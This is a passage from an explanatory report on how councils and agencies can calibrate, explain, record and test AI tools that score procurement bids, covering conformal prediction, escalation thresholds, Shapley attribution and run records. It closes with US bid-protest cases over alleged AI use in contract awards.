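If the council has such a sample, it can also use split conformal prediction to turn a single score into a range. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes this method as a way to convert any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one. The council can use it without knowing how the model works.

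The procedure for scores has four steps:

1. Collect items that both the tool and people have scored, and that played no part in building the tool. Suppose the council has 99 of these calibration items.
2. For each one, record the size of the tool's error, meaning the difference between its score and the human score, ignoring the sign.
3. Choose an error rate, such as 10 per cent, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary, to get 90. Take the 90th smallest error.
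4. Add and subtract that error from each new score. If the 90th smallest error is 1, a score of 3 becomes the range 2 to 4.

The range is guaranteed to contain the human score for a new item at least 90 per cent of the time, provided the item comes from the same source as the 99. The new item's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 in 100. Ties can only raise that chance.

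The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new items resemble the calibration items closely enough that shuffling them together would make no difference. If the council calibrates the tool on home-care bids and then uses it for software contracts, the guarantee no longer holds. It may also fail if bidders learn what gets a good verdict and start writing their bids to match.

The 90 per cent is also only an average. If four-fifths of bids are straightforward and the range covers 97 per cent of those, it can miss 38 per cent of the difficult ones and still meet the target. The council would mostly want help with the difficult ones. The average is also over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky set of 99 can give somewhat lower coverage.

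In the simple version, the width of these ranges also can't show which bids to check, because every bid gets the same margin of plus or minus 1. A better version first makes a rough uncertainty estimate for each item and measures the errors relative to it. If calibration then gives a multiplier of 1.5, a bid with a score of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.4 gets a margin of 0.6. Its range is 3.4 to 4.6, and the only whole score in that range is 4. A bid with a score of 3 and an uncertainty of 1.4 gets a margin of 2.1, so its range covers the whole scale from 1 to 5 and a person clearly needs to check it.

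Sheng and colleagues apply several of these adaptive methods to LLM judges, starting from the token probabilities for each rating, and measure uncertainty by the width of the range. They also show that trimming a range to the whole scores inside it preserves the guarantee, because raters can give only whole scores.

A guarantee doesn't make a range informative. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee would hold even if the uncertainty estimates were random noise, but the ranges would then be useless. On a five-point scale, "2 to 4" includes most of the possible scores. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, adds that another model, or the same model with a slightly different prompt, may score the same text differently, so a range from one judge can be misleadingly narrow. Liu therefore averages the ranges from several judges, giving more weight to the reliable ones, then calibrates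 the result again on fresh items.

### Thresholds, shortlists and escalation

The basic routing rule is to accept a verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise to escalate the item to a better but more expensive judge, which may be a person or a stronger model.

Escalation helps only if the second judge is more accurate than the first on the escalated items. Suppose the council's tool is right on 240 of its 300 verdicts. The software sends the 60 with the lowest confidence to the evaluator, and the tool was right on 30 of these. If she gets 45 right, the total rises to 255. If they are so hard that she gets only 25 right, the total falls to 235. Her accuracy on the other 240 does not affect the total. Jain and colleagues used a threshold of 0.62, which sent 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. The people were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on those 280.

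Li and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold by labelling about 100 local items, testing each possible threshold on them, and picking the one that escalates the fewest items while staying within two percentage points of the stronger judge's accuracy. A threshold can look better on a small sample than it really is, so they apply the two-point limit to a pessimistic estimate of the loss in accuracy (a one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound) rather than to the observed loss. In one of their trials, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points on the sample, but the pessimistic estimate was 4.3 points, so they raised the threshold to 0.95.

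Jung and colleagues offer a formal guarantee of how often the verdicts a tool accepts will agree with people. The user chooses a target, such as 90 per cent agreement. The procedure starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step, each time using human-labelled items to calculate how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. If 4 of 100 accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels, the upper limit (at 90 per cent certainty) is just under 8 per cent, so the threshold can go lower. If 6 disagree, the limit is just over 10 per cent, so the procedure stops at the previous threshold. The same method can set thresholds for a chain of judges, in which a cheap model goes first, stronger models judge the items it can't settle, and any items that remain get no automatic verdict.

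Confidence thresholds are harder to use when the tool has to pick one winner from many candidates. With twenty bids, the probability is spread over twenty options, so even a correct top choice may get a low probability, and higher confidence no longer reliably means fewer mistakes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, address this by first drawing up a shortlist. They take past cases in which people chose a winner and record where the tool had ranked it. If the conformal calculation shows that the tool's top three contain the human choice at least 90 per cent of the time, the shortlist has three entries. The tool then names a winner only if that candidate leads the others on the shortlist by a large enough margin. Otherwise, it abstains or escalates.

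If the tool also picks correctly from the shortlist at least 90 per cent of the time when it names a winner, the two rates multiply to give at least 81 per cent overall. This figure also assumes that a larger lead does not make the shortlist more likely to omit the right answer, which is supported by experiments but not by proof. With a shortlist, an evaluator might have to compare only three bids instead of twenty. However, each past competition counts as only one calibration item, and few councils have run a hundred comparable ones. The method suits AI developers much better because they can collect thousands of human choices between chatbot answers.

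### A number without a reason

The main objection to this approach is that a confidence figure doesn't show why a verdict might be wrong. If Alder Care's 4 is marked "55% confident", the evaluator knows that she should check it, but not whether to look at the absence plan, the missing turnover figure or something else in the eighty pages. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Predictions* that confidence scores "do not imply that the model knows why it might be wrong". The figure also gives someone like CK, the refused phone customer, nothing to dispute.

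Supporters reply that the confidence figure is meant for choosing which verdicts to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat "when should we believe an output?" and "why?" as separate questions that need separate tools. On this view, once the software has flagged a doubtful verdict, the evaluator should judge the bid afresh, as the Texas scorers do, and she may do that better without an explanation of why the verdict was flagged. She can use the time she saves on the other verdicts to read this bid carefully.

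Behzad and colleagues also suggest a partial remedy. They took a model that predicts whether a person's income is above $80,000 and trained a decision tree, a simple flowchart of yes-or-no questions, on its right and wrong predictions. The tree sorted people into groups, and users saw the model's accuracy "for similar individuals" beside its overall accuracy of 80 per cent. The council's tool might similarly display, "On bids with a one-page absence plan, this tool matched the panel 55 per cent of the time." That would suggest where to look, but the tree was only 66 per cent accurate at telling the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, and a pattern among similar bids may not explain what went wrong with a particular bid.

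The reply works reasonably well for the verdicts that reach a person, but it doesn't help with the rest. In the council's example, 30 of the 240 accepted verdicts are wrong, and routing gives nobody a reason to open them. If a well-known name raises a score, it may well raise the confidence too. Li and colleagues' tests of JEV similarly showed that routing works where the first judge is "competent but uncertain" and works badly where it is "confidently misled". A random check of one accepted verdict in ten, as in Texas, would find about three of the council's 30 errors. That is enough to warn the council of a problem, but the other errors, roughly 27, would go uncorrected.

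Routing also makes explanations more important for the people it affects. If a European university accepted every high-confidence mark without human review, its students would have a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR, and the confidence figure could not serve as one.

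## The case for showing the evidence and leaving out the verdict

Some people think an evaluation tool should find and link the relevant passages and leave the judging to the evaluator. The tool would show no score or confidence figure.

Showing her only the evidence lets her check it without trusting the model. The tool's written reason for giving Alder Care a 4 included the turnover figure but not the fact that it covered only office staff. If she reads the bidder's own sentence instead, she can see that the figure leaves out the carers, even if she knows nothing about the model or its error rate.

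Hiding the tool's score could also make the council's decision easier to defend, because evaluators can't copy a score they haven't seen. George Mason University expects losing bidders to ask whether evaluators independently checked the tool's output, and it favours arrangements that let officials show they used their own judgement.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023) makes the case in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* with two imaginary friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always announces an answer, even when unsure, and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never offers an answer. Miller regards most tools that explain their verdicts as versions of Bluster. At a talk, only three people in an audience of over 100 preferred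 Bluster to Prudence.

Miller calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI" and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool filters out four of the seven possible diagnoses as unlikely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent colour change count against it. She can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before she decides.

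For Alder Care, the options are the scores from 1 to 5. An evaluator who is considering a 4 might see this:

> - For, page 31: "Our team leader and both deputies will remain on this contract for its full term."
> - Against, page 44: "Turnover among our office staff was 9 per cent last year." No figure was found for carers.
> - Against, page 52: "Agency staff will cover long absences where possible."

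She could then ask for the evidence on a 2 or a 3.

Miller argues, in part, that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option and look only for evidence that supports it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that justifies its own score of 4 gives an evaluator little help in finding such evidence. Miller also wants the evaluator to control which options she examines, since a conventional tool gives her no further help once she rejects its answer.

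Miller concedes that this approach gives the evaluator more work. In earlier experiments, designs that made people think slightly reduced overreliance, but people liked them least, so the show of hands for Prudence may not predict what busy staff will use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) raises the same concern, since people who ignore a tool's reasons may ignore its evidence too. Miller therefore recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. The council's contract fits that description, but its 300 separate scores fit less well, because at three passages per score the evaluator would have to read 900 passages and make 300 judgements.

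Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later tried to make the idea more precise in *Towards the New XAI*. They use "weight of evidence", which compares how likely a piece of evidence is if an option is right with how likely it is if the option is wrong. If 60 per cent of bids that deserve a 4 name their deputies and only 20 per cent of other bids do, named deputies are three times as likely in a bid that deserves a 4 as in one that doesn't. The weight is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is positive for evidence in favour of the option and negative for evidence against it.

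Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built an assistant of this kind for people who report illegal posts to online platforms. It gives arguments for and against applying several provisions of German criminal law, with none selected in advance. The researchers tested it against a conventional assistant in a trial with 450 people.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that also ranks the options. Each piece of evidence in a network has a starting weight and supports or attacks other items, and a fixed formula calculates the strength of each option. In the paper's medical illustration, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. A doctor who thinks the system gives a symptom too much weight can change the weight and see the ranking update.

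That makes the evidence easier to contest, but it also brings back something close to a verdict. Yin and colleagues describe the ranking as the system's preferences rather than a final decision, but a hurried evaluator may not notice the difference. Miller had already warned that showing a probability for each option could make people fixate on the most likely one.

### Six kinds of input-output mapping

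A tool can link its output to a bid in at least six ways, which vary widely in cost. In this table, a run is one use of the model to process a bid and produce an output.

| Mapping | Extra computing | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation with its location | Almost none | These words appear in the bid at this place |
| Table from criterion to passage | One run per bid, or one per criterion | These passages bear on this criterion |
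| Citation written by the model | A little more output | This passage supports this sentence |
| Removal and rerun | One run per passage, or about 32 with random removals | The output depended on this passage |
| Heat map from the model's internals | Almost none, up to the equivalent of a few runs | The model drew on these words |
| Counterfactual edit | At least one run per edit | This change would have changed the verdict |

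A verbatim quotation is the easiest evidence to check, because ordinary software can search the bid for the exact words and reject any quotation it can't find. The check doesn't protect against missing context. If the sentence after the promise on page 31 is "This is subject to funding", a quotation of the promise alone is accurate but misleading.

The link also has to lead to the original document. Some tools shorten long material before the main model processes it, and the model may then cite the shortened text. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper on systems that fetch documents before answering, calls this "attribution laundering". It reports one test in which a tool's citations had a precision of 0.86 against the tool's own summaries but only 0.12 against the source passages.

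A table that maps criteria to passages has a row for each criterion and a column for each bid, with page links in the cells. Evaluators who have to compare twenty bids on staff continuity can read across one row. The table also makes gaps visible. An empty cell implies that the bid contains nothing on the criterion, which is a much stronger claim than a link to page 31 and much harder to check.

When a model writes its own citations, it generates the page reference just as it generates the reason, so someone has to check whether the page supports the sentence. Software does not do this check reliably. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested whether eight automatic scorers could tell supported statements from unsupported ones. One scorer had an AUROC of 0.90 on short factual claims but 0.53, barely better than chance, on a set of long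 answers. None of the eight stayed close to the best on every dataset. An LLM judge avoided such large drops, but it cost about 100 times as much and was not always the best.

These three kinds of mapping concern what the bid contains. The other three concern what influenced the model's output, so they require one. A tool that leaves out the verdict could score the bid privately and show the evaluator the passages that most influenced the score, but those passages would reflect a judgement she can't see.

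The simplest way to measure influence is to remove one passage at a time and run the tool again. An eighty-page bid with 400 paragraphs would need 400 runs for a single score. *ContextCite* needs fewer runs. It removes many passages at random in each run, records how the probability of the original output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each passage a weight. In its experiments, 32 runs were enough. The explanation still takes 32 times as much computation as the answer, though the runs can happen at the same time, and an evaluator can request an explanation only when she wants one. Explaining all 300 of the council's scores would take 9,600 extra runs.

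Heat maps, which colour the words that seem to have mattered most, can take much less computation. Many use attention weights, the numbers that control how much a model draws on each earlier token as it generates the next one. The model computes these anyway, but it has many "attention heads", each with its own weights and function. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a model answering a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. One head concentrates its weight on the three field-goal distances, while two others concentrate theirs on apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads to make a heat map mixes useful signals with noise, and works well for some models and badly for others.

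Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learn how much to rely on each head by comparing its weights with the effects of real removals. Training takes about 64,000 runs but is needed only once for each model. Each new heat map takes less than half the time of a single run and is about as accurate as one based on many removals. Like the probes that estimate confidence, the method needs access to the model's internals. Another kind of heat map uses gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each token. In the same tests, this approach took more computing and was less accurate than the trained method.

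A counterfactual explanation tells the user how a specific edit to the input would change the score. For example, a rival bidder that promises a team leader but no deputy might be told, "Had the bid named a deputy, the score would be 5." This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested might be enough for CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract. To check that the statement is true, the tool has to score the edited bid, and it may have to try many edits before one changes the score. The statement also applies only to the tool's scoring, so a panel of experienced assessors might still give the edited bid a 4.

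### Two passages that say the same thing

Removing one passage at a time is misleading when a bid repeats itself, as when Alder Care makes its staffing commitment on both page 31 and page 58. If the tool gives the bid a 4 with either passage or both, and a 2 with neither, removing just one leaves the score at 4, so neither passage appears to affect it.

With both passages present, the score is 4. Removing only page 31 leaves the score at 4 because page 58 is still there, so page 31 appears to contribute 4 − 4 = 0. Removing only page 58 gives the same result, although the two passages together contribute two points.

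The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids this. It adds the passages one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each passage adds when it arrives:

- Page 31 first, then page 58: page 31 raises the score from 2 to 4 and adds 2. Page 58 adds 0.
- Page 58 first, then page 31: page 58 adds 2. Page 31 adds 0.

Each passage adds 2 in one order and 0 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. The two values sum to 2, which is exactly the difference between the score with both passages and the score with neither. For any number of passages n, the formula is:

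> φ_i = sum over all sets S without passage i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the score when the bid contains only the passages in S, and |S| is the number of passages in S. With two passages, both fractions are 1/2, so page 31 gets 1/2 × (4 − 2) + 1/2 × (4 − 4) = 1.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want AI search engines to pay websites fairly for the content they use. *MaxShapley*, their paper, lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets. The shares must sum to the total. Contributors that always add the same amount must get equal shares, and a contributor that never adds anything must get nothing. If two scores are added together, each contributor's share of the combined score must equal the sum of its shares of the two.

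However, a Shapley value of 1 doesn't mean that the bid would lose a point without page 31. It would lose nothing. The same value can also come from quite different bids:

| How the two passages work | Neither | Page 31 only | Page 58 only | Both | Lost by removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each repeats the other | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds a separate point | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
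| Neither counts without the other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

An evaluator who doubts page 31 needs to know which of these rows applies. If the passages repeat each other, she can ignore her doubt as long as page 58 is sound. If neither counts without the other, both points are at risk. She can't tell from the Shapley value alone, but she can from the four scores. A summary such as "4 with either passage, 2 with neither" is also easier to understand than a formula.

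Two passages need only four scores, one for each combination. That number doubles with each extra passage, so ten passages need 1,024 scores and twenty need more than a million. The usual shortcut is to average over a random sample of the orders in which passages can be added. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 random orders for about ten sentences, and replaces the language model with a small trained one that estimates how useful each set of sentences is.

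Chen and colleagues constructed a case much like the Alder Care one, in which the question asks for the latest standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two sentences give the new dose and two name the medical officer responsible. Removing one sentence at a time gives all four a value between −0.1 and 0.1, whereas their Shapley values are between 0.5 and 0.8. On ordinary question sets, though, the two methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant sentences above irrelevant ones (0.784 against 0.779 on one set). Shapley values are therefore worth the extra computing mainly when the material repeats itself, as bids often do by putting a selling point in both the summary and the detailed plan. Finding near-identical passages first and removing them together takes less computing. Cutting pages 31 and 58 together takes one run and shows the full loss of two points.

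Patel and colleagues avoid the reruns. Their method breaks an answer into key points, asks a model to rate how well each source supports each point, and calculates exact Shapley values from the ratings. If page 31 is rated 1.0 for a point and page 58 is rated 0.6, the method splits the first 0.6 equally between them and assigns the remaining 0.4 to page 31, so page 31 gets 0.7 and page 58 gets 0.3. This took less than 6 per cent of the computing needed for the full calculation. But the method never tests how removing a source would change the original answer, so its values measure each source's share of the support for the answer, not whether the tool used that source.

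Even a full set of reruns covers only the passages someone thought to remove. *Cited but Unused* also points out that removing a passage changes little if the model can produce the same answer from memory.

### What the tool leaves out

Leaving out the score doesn't remove the model's judgement, because the tool still selects which passages the evaluator sees. Three promises and one small weakness will look like a 4 even if the tool hides the number. If Alder Care's well-known name makes the model more favourable, the model may choose quotations that are genuine but flattering. Miller's diagnostic tool has the same problem at an earlier stage, since a doctor is less likely to consider a disease that the tool has filtered out.

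Omissions are especially hard to notice. The evaluator can check a cited passage in seconds, but to find an important passage that the tool missed, she has to read all eighty pages herself. Even a good tool will miss things fairly often. If it finds each relevant passage 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and a criterion depends on five passages, it will find all five only 59 per cent of the time.

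George Mason University describes how this could go wrong in a hypothetical contract for cybersecurity services. An agency receives twenty proposals of several hundred pages each and uses an AI tool to summarise them by criterion. Officials still read the proposals and decide the ratings. A losing bidder protests that the summaries left out important strengths described deep in its proposal, and the officials struggle to explain why the tool favoured some material over the rest. The tool gave no scores, so showing only evidence would not have prevented the dispute.

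The missing text may never have reached the model. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, examined software that selects and packs source text into a model's limited input. In 118 of 221 selected cases, the packing step had cut the text that contained the answer. After they repaired that step, the text survived in all 221. Quotations and heat maps would not have revealed the fault, because they can show only text that the model received.

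Supporters of showing evidence can reply, in part, that the tool can also list what it did not cite. For Alder Care, the list might show that the tool cited pages 31, 44, 52 and 58, processed the other pages without citing them, and could not process a scanned annex. Ozturk and Aydiner propose a similar rule for records of AI output. When a measurement is unavailable, the record should mark it as unavailable and give the reason, instead of using a zero or a default score. Under such a rule, "no turnover figure for carers found" and "annex not processed" would be separate entries, and the evaluator would know to open the annex.

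This works well for text that the model never received, because ordinary software can compare the bid with the model's input and list every gap. It works less well when the model received a passage and wrongly treated it as irrelevant. A list of 76 uncited pages is accurate but hardly narrows the search. The tool could put the uncited passages closest to the criterion at the top, such as paragraphs that mention staff, or pick a few uncited pages at random for the evaluator to read, much as Texas rechecks a random sample of test answers. The council could also ask each bidder to list the pages it considers most relevant to each criterion. Any page on Alder Care's list that the tool had not cited would be an obvious place to look, although a bidder has little reason to point out its weaknesses.

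## The case for run records and tests over explanations

A list of the pages that a tool did not cite is easy to trust because ordinary software can make it without asking the model. People who favour run records want most of an organisation's evidence about its tool to be produced this way. In their view, a written reason, a stated confidence level and a citation chosen by the model all come from the same model that gave the verdict, and none of them proves anything about what the verdict was based on. Asking the model for a better explanation just produces another output with the same problem.

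They would rather have the council store what happened each time it used the tool, and test the tool by changing its inputs.

### What a run record holds

George Mason University wants records of AI-assisted evaluation to cover how staff used the tool, what it produced, what evaluators accepted or rejected, and how they reached their conclusions. For a tool like the council's, that means keeping at least the following.

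| Item | Why the council needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | A supplier can update a model without changing the product's name, and the new version may score the same bid differently |
| Full instructions, with the version of the scoring guide | Otherwise nobody can check whether the tool applied the published criteria |
| The bid as the model received it | Software may have cut or shortened the text before the model processed it |
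| The raw output, with every artefact | An edited copy can hide a mistake, or hide who made it |
| Runs that staff discarded | Someone could run the tool five times and keep the score they liked |
| The evaluator's response, with her name, the time and her reasons | It is the only evidence that a person judged the bid |

If the evaluator also gives her own score before she sees the tool's, the council can later measure overreliance.

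The software around the model has to write this record. The Georgia Technology Authority's tool did not track scores or versions, so staff added some of these safeguards by hand. They also prompted the model to list "all reference documents consulted during the evaluation process", with file names and versions. But the model generates this list, so the list could include a file the model never received. The software that sends the files can log them without that risk.

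Ozturk and Aydiner point out that a record can be complete, signed and open to independent checking and still describe a wrong answer. A common way to protect a record is to store a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. This shows that nobody has changed Alder Care's 4 since the tool produced it, but not that the bid deserved a 4.

### Why the same bid can get a different score later

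Suppose that, six months after the award, a rival bidder challenges Alder Care's score of 4. The council loads the stored bid, instructions and settings, runs the tool again and gets a 3. The record may still be accurate, because language models often give different outputs for identical inputs.

Some of the variation is deliberate. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a 2024 study by Atil and colleagues, who ran five models repeatedly under settings meant to be deterministic and saw accuracy vary by up to 15 per cent. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000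 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs.

Much of this comes from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 plus 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

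A language model adds up many numbers to produce each token. The companies that host models process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, which can change the rounding. Alder Care's score may therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This usually makes no difference, but if "4" and "3" are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model produces. If the tool writes its reasons first, one changed word near the start can also change the text that follows.

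Low-level routines called batch-invariant kernels fix this by doing the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. When He and Thinking Machines Lab switched them on, all 1,000 outputs were identical. A council that hosts its own model could use them too, but one that rents a model can do so only if the supplier offers them. Even with these kernels, a council cannot reproduce a bid's score once the supplier has withdrawn the model version that produced it.

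Even where it works, repeatability can hide how close a decision was. Suppose ordinary runs would give Alder Care a 4 about 55 per cent of the time and a 3 otherwise. A perfectly repeatable tool would return the same score every time. Twenty ordinary runs of the stored bid may be more informative. If 14 of them give a 4, the original score of 4 was typical. If none do, either that score was a fluke or something about the service has changed.

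### A test before the council uses the tool

The council can also learn a good deal about the tool before anyone's contract depends on it. It could take 50 bids from competitions that are already over and have the tool score each one for staff continuity in several versions:

- The original bid, scored twice. The number of differences shows how much scores vary by chance.
- The same bid under an unknown company's name and under a well-known one. Staff have to change the name everywhere, including page headers and email addresses.
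- The same bid with an irrelevant claim added, such as "Our website won a regional design award."
- The same bid with a relevant change, so that the managers stay for six months instead of three years.

The relevant change is there because a tool that gave every bid a 3 would pass all the other tests perfectly.

Suppose the results look like this:

| Change to the bid | Scores that changed, out of 50 | Up | Down |
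|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Well-known name in place of an unknown one | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Irrelevant award added | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Managers stay six months, not three years | 41 | 1 | 40 |

The tool clearly responds to staffing commitments, as it should. It also seems to favour well-known names. Changing the name changed 15 scores, compared with four by chance, and 13 of the 15 went up. If chance alone decided the direction of each change, 13 or more would go up only about once in 270 tests. The award made little or no difference, although 50 bids are too few to rule out a small effect.

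The direction of the changes matters because the total alone can mislead. A noisy tool might change 15 scores in any test, with about half rising and half falling. A tool can also score consistently and still favour famous names, so the "over 90% consistency in scoring" that the Georgia Technology Authority reports for its tool does not replace a name-swap test.

Small tests give weaker evidence than they seem to. Ozturk and Aydiner changed a value in the source text in five cases, and their system's answer changed to match each time. A system that followed its source 55 per cent of the time would still pass all five cases about one time in twenty. Ozturk and Aydiner call the result a partial observation, which seems right.

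If the tool compares several bids in one run, the effect of their order needs a separate test. With twenty bids, the council can move the first bid to the end after each run, and twenty runs are enough to put every bid in every position once. The council can then count how often the winner changes and check whether bids do better near the top. A tool that scores each bid in a separate run avoids this problem.

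The test takes six runs for each bid, or 300 for one criterion, which is as many as the verdicts in a single competition of twenty bids. The main expense is staff time, since staff have to edit the bids and agree on which changes are irrelevant. The council would also have to repeat the test whenever the model changes. If the supplier updates the model halfway through a competition, one version will have assessed ten of the bids and another version the other ten.

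If a test shows that vendor names affect the result, the council can remove them. Georgia's agency lists removing vendor identifiers as one of its tool's functions. Removing names may not be enough, because an eighty-page bid can also identify the bidder through past contracts and managers' names.

### The published criteria and the official's own judgement

In US federal procurement, losing bidders can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Either way, the agency has to use its files to defend its decision.

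The agency must be able to show that it judged the bids by the criteria it published. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), a decision on a $449 million Army contract, explains that GAO checks whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable, followed the stated criteria and treated bidders equally, but does not rescore the proposals. The National Law Review lists unstated evaluation criteria and inconsistent analysis among the faults that AI-assisted evaluation can introduce. If a tool gives higher scores to well-known companies and officials adopt those scores, reputation has become an unpublished criterion, even if nobody intended it. A name-swap test can detect this, but a written reason that never mentions the company's name would hide it.

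The official who picks the winner, called the source selection authority (SSA), must also use independent judgement. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, quotes the federal rule that the SSA may rely on other people's reports, but that the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment". The file must also give the reasons for any trade-off, such as paying more for a stronger bid. *Abdicated Judgment* cites two court decisions on what this requires. In *Information Sciences* (2007), the court allowed officials to adopt an evaluation team's analysis if the decision also contained independent reasoning. *Serco* (2008) established that it isn't enough to "parrot back" each bid's strengths and weaknesses.

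AI makes it easy to produce a file that appears to meet these standards. Tillipman imagines an understaffed official who receives a fifty-page report from an AI tool, with ratings, a narrative for each bid and a recommended winner. The official finds no obvious errors and adopts it. Tillipman calls this the "documentation paradox", because the file is longer than before and contains the kind of tables and analysis that the law requires, but nobody in the agency did the thinking.

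When people had to write such reports themselves, a detailed one was at least some evidence that somebody had read the bids. A run record can restore part of that evidence by showing, for example, that an official approved the tool's report unchanged 15 minutes after it was delivered. An agency that works this way has a reason not to keep the times. A slow approval proves little, because the report may have sat in a queue.

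Officials relied on other people's analysis long before AI, and courts accepted it, but Tillipman argues that an official can ask a human evaluator what she meant and send her back to look again. With a commercial AI tool, the agency may have no right to see the logs or learn how the system weighed the criteria, so Tillipman wants agencies to secure those rights in the contract. This supports the case for records, but logs alone would not be enough. Tillipman also wants the tool to show evaluators readable reasons that follow the criteria, link to the proposals and can be revised or rejected.

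### Disputes in which nobody can show what the AI did

Some agencies plan to keep less. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, by the American law firm Burr & Forman, describes a contract notice from US Special Operations Command. According to the notice, AI may help summarise proposals, check them against the requirements and identify possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff will make all final judgements, but the tool is "an output-only system", and "Any generated report data is not saved."

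If an agency deletes the tool's output, nobody can later find out whether a weakness recorded in the file came from a person or the tool, which two losing bidders have tried to establish. There may be good reasons for deleting it, since bids contain trade secrets, and George Mason University warns agencies to find out whether AI platforms retain proposal data or use it to train models. But the agency already has to store the bids securely, so it could presumably keep the output with them.

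After losing a $472 million order for cloud services, Salient CRGT alleged that a Defense Department agency had used AI instead of its own staff to judge the quotations. The agency attested that "human evaluators" had assessed them (GAO, *Salient CRGT, Inc*, 2026). Salient did not respond to this in its next filing, so GAO dismissed the allegation as abandoned. GAO therefore never decided whether AI had been used, or whether its use would have mattered. Burr & Forman suggest that Salient dropped the point because it lacked the information to support it.

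TRAX International Corporation bid about $420 million to provide support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and lost to a company that bid $29.4 million more. The Army had assigned TRAX's proposal a weakness for planning to reassign existing staff by "mirroring" the range's organisational structure. TRAX objected that the relevant section described no such plan and that the proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section. The Army conceded the error, but GAO denied TRAX's protest in May 2026, partly because the official who chose the winner had not mentioned the weakness when explaining why the other bid was better. GAO's decision doesn't discuss AI.

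TRAX then sued. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports the company's claim that the weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" and that no evaluator had checked its invented references to the proposal. The Army declined to comment on the case. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, the Army says the official who chose the winner did not use AI. TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board had used it, and that the official simply adopted the board's findings.

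TRAX may be wrong about the cause, since people also misread proposals. A run record could settle this quickly. If the board used a tool and its stored output contains the passage about mirroring, the mistake began with the tool. If the output doesn't contain it, a person probably introduced it. The record would not show whether TRAX should have won. TRAX argues that, with such a large price difference, removing the weakness could have changed the result. The Army can test how the weakness affects a tool's output by rerunning the tool without it, but it can't run the same test on the official.

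Agencies can lose cases over poor records whether or not they use AI. GAO upheld protests by Amentum Technology and SOS International against a Defense Intelligence Agency award because the evaluation was "unsupported by the record and inadequately documented". But documentation requirements vary. In the Salient case, GAO noted that the rules require only limited documentation for orders of that type. Federal News Network reports that no federal procurement rule deals specifically with AI in bid evaluation.

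Any rule on records would also miss the tools that agencies don't know about. The National Law Review calls staff use of AI without their employer's approval "shadow AI". An evaluator who pastes a bid into a public chatbot leaves no run record in the agency's files.

### Record rules in Oregon and Australia

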